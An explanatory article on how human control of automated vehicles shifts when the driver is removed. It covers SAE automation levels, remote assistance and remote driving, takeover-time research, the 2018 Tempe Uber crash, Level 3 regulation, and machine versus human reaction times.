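# Human control of automated vehicles after the driver is removed

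## Driving as a control loop and the places a human can occupy

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are the best-known example. When the driver is removed, software takes over some decisions about the vehicle, while others stay with people who may be in the back seat, a control room or a company office. How much control they have depends on which decisions they can change and how quickly a change takes effect.

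In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force. Under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

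Most of the vocabulary is older and comes from J3016, a voluntary standard. SAE International, an association of transport engineers, published it as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* reproduces part of a technically equivalent ISO edition, which is now due for revision.

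### Sense, decide, act, sense again

Driving repeats a short cycle called the decision loop. A driver looks at the road, decides what to do, moves the wheel or a pedal, and looks again at a scene that the movement has changed. An ADS runs the same loop. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of both human and machine into sensing, planning and acting.

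When a delivery van blocks the lane ahead of an automated car, the car's cameras and laser scanners detect it. Perception software locates the car, groups the sensor readings into objects and identifies them, and prediction software estimates where each object will be a little later. One planning module then chooses an action, such as waiting or overtaking, a second plans a collision-free path for that action, and a third sets the speed along the path. A controller turns the result into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. As the car moves, the sensors take new readings, and the next round can correct small errors from the last. A human driver responds to the van through attention, conscious perception, working memory and a choice of response, though Shi and colleagues warn that this account leaves out much of what people do.

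A driver takes time to respond, and takes longer when the event is unexpected. According to Markkula (2014), most models of routine driving assume that the driver adjusts steering and pedals continuously, with a fixed lag of about 0.2 seconds between nerve and muscle. Models of near-accidents usually assume open-loop control, in which the driver makes a single braking or steering movement without correcting it on the way. Drawing on field studies, *Longitudinal driving*, a TU Delft course text, gives a delay of 0.6 to 1.5 seconds between an unexpected event and the driver's corrective action. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 8 to 21 metres in that time.

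### Where to go, which manoeuvre to make, how to steer

Not every driving decision has to be made that often. *Modeling Driver Behavior* (Salvucci, 2006) uses a division that the psychologist John Michon made in 1985 and that most of the field has adopted.

Strategic decisions set the destination and route, and they hold for minutes or hours, often for the whole trip. Tactical decisions choose a manoeuvre, such as changing lane, waiting for a gap at a junction or pulling round a van, and they last from seconds to about a minute. Operational decisions control the small wheel and pedal movements that keep the car in its lane and at its distance from the vehicle ahead, and each is out of date within a second.

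The layers affect one another. Drifting towards the left of the lane changes which manoeuvres are safe, and a driver who needs the next exit will change lane sooner. Not every subtask belongs to a single layer. Drivers respond to other road users almost continuously in stop-and-go traffic or on a winding mountain road, but only occasionally on an empty straight one.

J3016 separates the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of driving, from strategic functions such as scheduling a trip and choosing its destination. The driving task includes all the operational and tactical functions: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The UN draft follows the same division. According to the summary in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global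 regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), an active ADS performs all the tactical and operational functions that the vehicle needs. Deciding whether, when and where to travel is therefore outside the driving task at every level of automation.

### The SAE levels and the question of fallback

The six SAE levels classify driving features by how much of the dynamic driving task the machine does and who takes over when it cannot continue.

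| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one of the two tasks each | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | ADS | ADS | A person who must be ready to take over |
| 4, high | ADS | ADS | ADS |
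| 5, full | ADS | ADS | ADS |

A level describes the feature that is running, so one car may offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. It also describes the role the designers intended for the person, whatever the person actually does. The text at iTeh Standards states explicitly that a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and ignores the road is still the driver.

Engineers build an ADS for particular roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, and these conditions are its operational design domain. The domain of a Level 3 traffic-jam feature may be dense motorway traffic, so a person must drive again once the jam clears. A Level 4 robotaxi's domain may end at the edge of a mapped city centre. In the table, Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no such boundary.

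When a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain or a component fails, a Level 3 ADS prompts the person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then drives on or brings the car to a safe stop. Some Level 3 features can pull onto an empty hard shoulder by themselves, but their makers do not guarantee this in every case. A Level 4 system must be able to handle either situation without human help. Its designers may prevent an occupant from taking over if they judge that a hurried intervention would raise the risk of a crash.

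The safe stop is called the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue. J3016 allows the vehicle to stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes, or drive itself back to the depot.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), thinks this allows too much latitude. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, then any system that reliably stops somewhere has achieved it and qualifies as Level 4. That would eliminate Level 3, because the textbook Level 3 feature stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond. Smith would distinguish the condition one should expect, given the road and the rest of the vehicle, from the condition a particular ADS can attain. A driveshaft that breaks in heavy traffic may leave any vehicle stuck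 in its lane, so stopping there is both the expected and the attainable result. If a deer knocks out the sensors, the car could still physically reach the shoulder, but the ADS can no longer detect whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best the ADS can do, but on Smith's account it has still failed to reach the expected condition.

Smith concedes that somebody would then have to rule on whether, say, a brake actuator belongs to the ADS or to the vehicle. That seems worth doing, because a car standing in a live lane is a hazard until someone decides what to do with it, and a definition that treats any stop as a success hides that decision. UN negotiators have meanwhile chosen a more modest term in a May 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in part of the draft with fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition.

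### In, on, out of and above the loop

People who discuss automated vehicles often place a human "in" or "out of" the loop, and they mean two different things by it.

One meaning of "out of the loop" concerns the driver's state of mind. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had used the term loosely for years before a group of them from Europe, North America and Japan agreed on definitions, published in 2019. A driver who has physical control of the vehicle and monitors the driving situation is in the loop, one who has given up physical control but still monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop. A person steering an ordinary car while absorbed in a phone call is therefore out of the loop. Monitoring requires the driver to understand the situation well enough to anticipate how it will develop. The researchers also treat the three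 states as parts of a continuum, which allows for intermediate cases such as a system that steers but lets the driver feel its movements through the wheel.

The other meaning concerns authority and is at least as old. In a 1972 US patent filing, Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace described a computer that could direct aircraft with the controller left out of the loop. The phrase referred to who gave the orders, not to the controller's attention. In this sense, a person is inside the loop when making the real-time decisions that move the vehicle, on the loop when watching the system drive and ready to step in, and outside the loop when taking no part in those decisions.

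One meaning can easily apply without the other. A backup driver who has dozed off still has full authority to brake but is unaware of the road. An alert passenger in a robotaxi may follow the traffic closely without being able to control the car. Read literally, the 2019 definitions put that passenger on the loop, because the passenger monitors without physical control. This reflects the definitions' limited scope more than a mistake. The researchers wrote them for vehicles whose designers expect a human to control or supervise the driving, and a robotaxi passenger is not expected to do either. How well people keep up supervision in the vehicles that require it is a question for experiments.

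A person can also hold authority from above the loop, a position that neither set of terms covers well. This person sets the goals, limits and permissions within which the system decides, and can change or withdraw them. The nearest thing in J3016 is its list of fleet operations: checking that vehicles are ready, engaging the ADS and putting the vehicle into service, authorising each trip, managing emergencies, dealing with the police, and disengaging the ADS at the end of service. Much of this is strategic in Michon's sense, but a person above the loop can do more than choose destinations. For example, an engineer who lowers the top speed in rain alters thousands of later manoeuvres without choosing where any car goes.

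### Advising a vehicle and driving it from a distance

Two of the new positions, remote assistance and remote driving, depend on a radio link, and the distinction between them matters a good deal in law. J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task, or the fallback, in real time. Australia's National Transport Commission gives plotting a way round an obstacle and checking a route suggested by the ADS as examples of assistance. In both, the ADS performs all of the driving task.

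Shi and colleagues argue that remote assistance and remote driving should be distinguished by where the human's input enters the vehicle's own processing, rather than by the equipment on the operator's desk. Input is assistance if it feeds only the sensing or planning stage, where the ADS can still check it, plan again or override it, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. In their example, a remote operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to "steer" over a dark patch on the road. If the vehicle takes this only as evidence that the patch is a shadow, and then plans its own path, the operator has assisted.

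The test is clear, but it measures the route of a signal and reveals little about the signal's consequences. Advice can matter as much as steering. Koopman (2026) recounts a case in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which a remote assistant answered "no" when asked whether a stopped school bus had active signals, and the robotaxi then passed the bus.

Other definitions of remote driving draw the line differently. The March 2022 version of the British standards body's vocabulary followed the SAE definition. The April 2023 version (BSI, 2023) added watching the road from beyond line of sight with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention, and it excludes such interventions from remote assistance. A person who watches the road remotely all day with a finger on a stop button, and never presses it, is therefore a remote driver in the British vocabulary. For Shi and colleagues, that person has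 not driven, because no input has reached the vehicle's controls.

The EU rules quoted by the French transport ministry's DGITM (2024) include another role, the remote intervention operator, who may do an on-board operator's tasks remotely where that is safe but must not drive. Some researchers also treat "remote intervention" as a separate category. It covers releasing a vehicle to continue, ordering a safe stop or switching the ADS off, all of which override the system without steering the vehicle.

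### One trip and six people

An automated vehicle is making a twenty-minute trip across town from a railway station to a hospital, at up to 50 km/h. Halfway there, a delivery van blocks the lane, and the only way round it crosses the centre line. Six people could influence this trip, though a single vehicle rarely involves all six.

| Person | Place in the system of authority | What the person can change | How quickly |
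|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of an ordinary car | Inside the loop | Route, manoeuvre, steering and braking | About 0.2 s in routine control, 0.6 to 1.5 s after a surprise |
| Backup driver at Level 3 | On the loop while watching; inside it after taking over | The same as the driver, once in control | The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after its request |
| Passenger in a Level 4 robotaxi | Outside the loop | Destination, and an early end to the trip if the service allows one | Minutes, or as soon as the car finds a place to stop |
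| Remote assistant | Outside the loop until the vehicle asks, then adviser on one decision | How the ADS interprets the van, or which path it takes | Seconds or longer, while the ADS keeps control |
| Remote driver | Inside the loop, at a distance | Manoeuvre, steering and braking | A human reaction time plus the delay of the link |
| Fleet manager | Above the loop | Whether the car runs at all, where it may go, which streets are closed to it | Minutes to days, for one car or the whole fleet |

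Several of these entries do not fit neatly into one position. The Level 3 backup driver must respond when the car issues a request but has no duty to watch the road, so the design permits this person's attention to be out of the loop until then. The passenger does none of the driving but sets one goal for the system by naming the hospital, and in that respect sits above the loop with the fleet manager. The remote assistant is the hardest to place because telling the car that it may cross the centre line is a tactical decision like a driver's, but the assistant cannot turn the wheel, and the ADS may reject the path if it detects an oncoming car.

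The six differ more when a child runs out from behind the van. The driver can brake within a second or so. The backup driver can do the same if already watching, and the remote driver can brake too, but later by the length of the delay. The passenger, the remote assistant and the fleet manager can't act in time, so the ADS has to respond alone. But people farther from the wheel, though slower to act, can affect more vehicles. If the van is the first of many on a street where a builder will be unloading all week, the fleet manager's slow decision to close the street is worth more than quick steering, because it spares every later car the same problem.

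In an ordinary car, the driver decides on the spot whether to cross the centre line to pass the van. In a driverless car, an engineer may have made that decision months earlier by writing a rule about solid lines, or a fleet manager may have made it that morning by closing the street to the cars. A remote assistant may also make it while the car waits behind the van. Removing the driver moves the human decision to another layer and another time.

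## Why a human who only watches is a poor backup

Level 2 and Level 3 cars both rely on a person to handle situations the software cannot. At Level 2 that person must watch the road throughout, while at Level 3 they only have to respond to a request to take over. Many researchers doubt that this backup works, and their doubt is the main safety argument for removing the driver altogether.

1. Automation takes over the routine part of driving.
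2. The person is left to monitor the automation and to act in rare emergencies.
3. People monitor badly when a system seldom fails, and while they are not driving they lose both skill and their sense of what is happening on the road.
4. So the backup is most likely to fail when the car needs it.

Even a poor backup catches some failures, so the weakness of human monitoring is not enough reason to remove the driver. Removing the driver makes a car safer only if the automation can handle those failures itself, or if engineers had been relying on the driver instead of building something better.

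### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument is older than automated cars. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it about process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away. The operator is then left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, often without much thought about how to support the operator in doing them.

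One task left to the human is taking over by hand. An experienced operator moves an industrial plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may take over like a novice. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator has to take over, so the task calls for more skill than normal operation does.

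It also takes time to understand the current situation. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to prepare and must decide on very little information.

Bainbridge thought effective monitoring was close to impossible for a person. She cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring is also difficult in principle. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, that person cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

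The half-hour figure may not transfer to driving, because a motorway gives people more to look at than a dial that hardly moves. The points about fading skill and missing context transfer better. Heikoop and Hagenzieker applied them to cars in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (2018), where they counted 128 skills that a newly licensed European driver should have. The user of a Level 3 system practises almost none of them, yet must be able to drive as well as in a manual car. Heikoop and Hagenzieker call that expectation misplaced. They acknowledge that their count is partly guesswork for the higher levels of automation, but the mismatch doesn't depend on the exact number.

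Bainbridge still expected people to stay heavily involved, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. She proposed alarms, simulator practice and a period of hands-on control in every shift. For failures that develop within a few seconds, as many road emergencies do, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

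### Losing track of a system that works

Twelve years later, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or choose an action. Different groups had different amounts of control, from deciding everything themselves to watching the program decide, until the program failed.

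Participants who had less control were slower to decide after the failure and had lower situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They took in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out the answer to passively receiving it. Intermediate levels of control reduced the loss of awareness.

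Endsley and David Kaber tested thirty people on a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating options, choosing and acting. Automating the action helped most while everything worked, but it made recovery worse when the automation broke down. This is a problem for driver assistance, which takes over steering and braking first.

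Reliability can add to the problem. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), participants had higher situation awareness when the automation failed than on drives without errors. Some of that difference may be because a failure is hard to miss, but it also fits the worry that a nearly perfect system gives people little reason to keep checking. Engineers can't solve this by adding artificial failures because, as Bainbridge pointed out, operators would then stop trusting the machine.

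### Drivers taking back the wheel

Researchers can stage the emergency in a driving simulator. In *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving* (2015), Louw, Merat and Jamson put 16 drivers aged 19 to 26 on a simulated motorway at 108 km/h. For one minute the participants drove, let the car drive while they watched the road, or let it drive while they read aloud from a tablet. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds away. At that moment the automation switched itself off with a beep.

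Drivers took longer to start steering after automation than when they had been driving all along, and they swerved harder. Even those who had been watching the road were slower to steer, though nobody crashed. Louw and colleagues concluded that physical control of the car mattered more than they had assumed, and that attention had a subtler effect. The study was small, and each driver faced much the same situation repeatedly, so most probably learned to expect the stationary vehicle. A real surprise might well cause a longer delay.

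*The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Louw, 2017) describes a larger experiment with a worse outcome, in which 75 drivers used a full-motion simulator at the University of Leeds. During automated driving, some had a clear view, while others had light fog, thick fog that hid the road, thick fog with a quiz on the screen, or a clear view with a memory task. When these conditions ended, a flashing symbol indicated that the automation was uncertain, and the driver had to judge whether to step in. In two of the six events, the car ahead braked hard, leaving three seconds to a collision that only the driver could prevent. The first time this happened, 19 drivers crashed and 54 did not.

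What the drivers had been doing beforehand had little effect on who crashed. Differences in where they looked disappeared within one to three seconds of the view clearing. Drivers who had seen less of the road took longer to resume control, but this did not predict collisions. Drivers who crashed tended to start braking or swerving too late for the speed at which the gap was closing. They had also looked at the centre of the road less consistently on the approach than the other drivers. Louw recommends that a car direct its driver's attention to a hazard at least six seconds ahead.

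Both experiments probably understate the problem, because the automation ran only for short periods and the experimenters decided when people disengaged. A commuter who chooses to stop paying attention after months without incident may be much less aware of the road than a participant whose view was blocked by artificial fog for two minutes.

### Hands on the wheel, then understanding

The measured length of a takeover depends on when the researcher stops timing it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found two common end points. Some researchers stop when the driver is physically ready, with hands on the wheel or a finger on the button that ends automated driving. Others stop at the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way.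 Liang and colleagues prefer the later point, because the time to physical readiness varies little between situations and may be largely reflex. Even a deliberate input does not prove that the driver has understood the traffic.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest collection of take-over times, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Times were measured from the request to take over, or from the critical event, to the driver's intervention. The 520 mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres. To find out why the means varied, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

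| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound, against a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers who have more time check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so a slow takeover can be careful, and a quick one may just be panicked braking. Takeover time alone is therefore a weak measure of safety, which agrees with Louw's findings on collisions.

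Averages also obscure the slowest drivers. The times have a long tail, and someone who needs ten seconds, or is asleep, is more likely to crash than someone close to the mean. The averages exclude participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe warning time, and nearly all of their studies took place in simulators.

Giving every driver a very long warning does not fully solve the problem. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse again when the request comes far too early, since people may take it for a false alarm. They suggest adapting the warning time to each driver by adding a buffer to a predicted takeover time. The prediction would have to work for the slowest drivers, whose takeover times are also the hardest to predict.

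### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver, whom Arizona later prosecuted, sat behind the wheel to supervise the automated system. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

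| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg while the car is travelling at about 71 km/h. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Laser scanning detects her too. The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", and the predicted path keeps changing. |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 s | The classification returns to an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans a path around it. |
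| 1.2 s | She is a bicycle again and fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software starts a one-second delay before any emergency response. |
| About 1 s | The test driver, who has been looking down towards the centre console, looks up. |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends. The car sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 s | The test driver takes the wheel, which switches the automated system off. |
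| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at about 63 km/h. |
| 0.7 s after impact | The test driver brakes. |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier movement when predicting its path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and they relied on the test driver to handle hazards the system did not.

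An alert driver would probably have had enough time to stop. At 71 km/h, a 1.5-second reaction followed by firm braking takes about 57 metres, and the car was more than 100 metres away when the radar detected the pedestrian. In the dark, a person would have seen her later than the radar did, but the Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver could likely have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It gave the test driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and its contributing factors included Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against their growing complacency. Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn, when it cut the crew to one. A camera recorded the driver's face, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

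The Tempe crash cannot show how often human backups fail, because it is a single case and the driver was severely inattentive, looking at her phone. It is better evidence that the presence of a backup led engineers to build weaker automation. They left out an emergency response because they expected the driver to provide it, but the system alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

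### Cameras, training and experience on the road

The most direct way to address the attention problem is to monitor the driver. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the car gives a warning if the driver looks away for too long. EU law has required distraction warnings in new cars since July 2026. The Leeds experiments offer some support for this technique, since drivers who looked steadily at the road centre were more likely to avoid a crash.

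A camera can check where a person is looking more easily than what the person expects to happen. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a very reliable assisted car on a test track for about half an hour. They then placed an object in its path that the car would not avoid. Reminders kept the participants' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still drove into the object while looking at it. Many had apparently assumed that the car would deal with it. Monitoring can stop a driver from looking at a phone for five seconds, which would have mattered a great deal in Tempe, but it does little to correct misplaced trust in the car.

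Training is the other common reply, and test drivers do seem to be quick. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded in real cars, less than half the average in the mostly simulated studies. They treat this as a difference between roads and simulators. Practice may explain part of it, since professional test drivers expect to intervene and people in experiments are about a second faster the second time. But the driver in Tempe was also a trained employee. Training also has to continue as the system improves, because drivers then intervene less often and get less practice. Companies can afford to keep training a few hundred test drivers, but hardly everyone who buys a car.

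Evidence from ordinary roads is more favourable to human drivers. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from Level 2 systems by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They examined 6,206 in detail, leaving out those made only to turn, change lane or stop at a light. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of cases, rather than waiting for an alarm.

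Wang and Zhou also looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the moment of disengagement. In 78.5 per cent of them, time to collision, the seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed, fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover. Drivers step in because a gap is closing, and brakes need time to work, so the handover did not necessarily cause the decline. But the most dangerous moment still tends to come after the system disengages, which is a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking ready until the driver's own braking takes effect.

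The drivers in this dataset also seem to have intervened for a fairly consistent reason. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was approaching the vehicle ahead faster than a human driver would have allowed at that distance. They were apparently comparing the system's driving with how they would have driven.

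The 364 drivers stepped in thousands of times between them, so it is too strong to say that people cannot supervise a car at all. But the argument depends on how often somebody should have taken over and didn't, which a collection of takeovers cannot show. Level 2 also makes supervision easier in one respect, because its users know they have to watch and today's systems need correcting often enough to remind them. Better systems will remove many of those reminders.

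### Where Level 3 stands in 2026

At Level 3, drivers can be less vigilant but must return to driving more abruptly, so safety depends heavily on the handover. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires that after a request to take over, the car normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins an automatic emergency stop. The car must also keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but some drivers in unhurried experiments have taken more than twenty, and the automatic stop is meant for drivers that slow.

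Few people have been able to buy a Level 3 car. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class for the time being, because demand was weak and the system was expensive. China's industry ministry, meanwhile, approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one from Changan for speeds up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox for up to 80 km/h, on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

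The reported reasons for the retreat in Germany were commercial. A feature that works mainly in slow motorway traffic is hard to sell at a high price, whether or not its handovers are safe. The retreat therefore doesn't prove that handing control back to a human fails, and with so few cars in use, there is little road evidence on whether Level 3 takeovers are safe.

### Cars without a steering wheel

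US regulators have begun to allow cars in which a handover cannot happen. On 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cleared Amazon-owned Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel and four inward-facing seats. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Zoox still needs state and local approval and may deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles over two years. It had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025.

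In June the same agency had proposed a rule that would let robotaxis operate without brake pedals. The proposal was still pending at the end of July, so manufacturers did not yet have general permission to leave the pedals out.

An occupant of such a car may be wide awake, an excellent driver and the first to notice a hazard, but still cannot steer away from it. The design rules out passenger interventions, including those that would have helped, but it also prevents engineers from leaving difficult cases to the person in the front seat, as Uber's engineers did. For any failure that develops within seconds, they must meet Bainbridge's condition for fast-moving plants: the automatic response must be reliable, or the vehicle should not be built if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

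## How much faster a machine reacts, and what that is worth

In a car with no steering wheel, nobody can make up for a late or wrong automatic response. An ADS starts braking sooner than a person, which can turn a serious collision into a near miss. But driverless cars also avoid many crashes for reasons largely unrelated to reaction speed, and these probably account for most of their safety record.

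### From detection to braking

A driver who brakes for a hazard has to notice it, recognise it, choose a response and move a foot to the brake pedal. Marc Green, a psychologist who reviewed the research in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), put the total at about 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects to brake, 1.25 seconds when the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as a car pulling out from the side. Moving the foot takes only 0.2 or 0.3 seconds, and the mental steps account for the rest of the time and most of the variation.

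An ADS has delays of its own. Many laser scanners sweep the scene ten times a second, so up to 0.1 seconds can pass before the next reading. Software then has to identify the object, predict its path and plan a response. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sets a target of 0.1 seconds for this processing. The brakes then take about 0.12 seconds to build up pressure with Bosch's electric brake booster, and several tenths of a second with older pumps. The total is about 0.3 seconds at best, and half a second or more with slower brakes.

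These figures assume that the software recognises the hazard at once, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe. A car that brakes hard at the first faint sign of an obstacle will also brake for steam and plastic bags, so engineers may choose to use some of the machine's speed advantage to collect more evidence, as Uber's did with their one-second delay.

### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

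d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with firm braking at 7 m/s², the braking distance is 12.8 metres whoever is driving. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 20.1 metres, for a total of about 33. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds adds 4.0 metres, for a total of about 17.

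| Speed | Stopping distance, 1.5 s reaction | Stopping distance, 0.3 s reaction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 19 m | 8 m | 56% |
| 30 mph | 33 m | 17 m | 49% |
| 70 mph | 117 m | 79 m | 32% |

A faster reaction shortens total stopping distance by a smaller percentage at higher speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while reaction distance grows only in proportion to speed.

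At 30 mph, the faster reaction prevents a collision only if the obstacle appears between about 17 and 33 metres ahead. Beyond 33 metres, both cars stop in time. If a pedestrian steps out 17 metres ahead, the machine just stops in time, while the human driver hits the pedestrian at the full 30 mph, 3 metres before the brakes would come on. At 25 metres, the human driver has started braking and hits the pedestrian at about 24 mph. If the pedestrian is closer than 17 metres, the machine cannot avoid the collision either, but it can reduce the impact speed.

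Slowing down in advance can shorten the stopping distance nearly as much as reacting faster. A person who approaches at 20 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react stops in 19 metres, about 2 metres more than the machine needs from 30 mph.

### Simulating a good human driver

To judge whether an automated car should have avoided a collision, engineers need to know what a good human driver would have done. In a laboratory, researchers can time a person's reaction from the moment a light comes on, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that a conflict on the road often has no clear starting moment. A van edging out of a side street, for example, becomes a hazard gradually. Engineers therefore simulate a driver, and they have to decide how quick and cautious that driver should be.

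UN Regulation No. 157 forbids an active Level 3 lane-keeping system from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation offers a way to identify preventable collisions by simulating "a skilled and attentive human driver" when another car cuts in, when the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or when the car ahead brakes. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of about 7.6 m/s². If this driver could have avoided the collision, the automated car should avoid it too.

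For cut-ins, the regulation also sets a threshold directly. Provided the other car's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters its lane, is more than

v_r/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_r is the speed at which the gap is closing. The fraction is the time to collision that a car would need if it braked instantly at 6 m/s², and the remaining 0.35 seconds allows for its reaction. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. The regulation thus gives the machine less than a third of the 1.15 seconds that it gives the simulated human.

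A driver can react quickly and still be careless. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) separates competence (skill at driving) from care (timely awareness of risk). It also warns that a car held to an overcautious standard would be less useful as transport. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes an alternative driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which includes some care by braking gently early to avoid braking harshly later.

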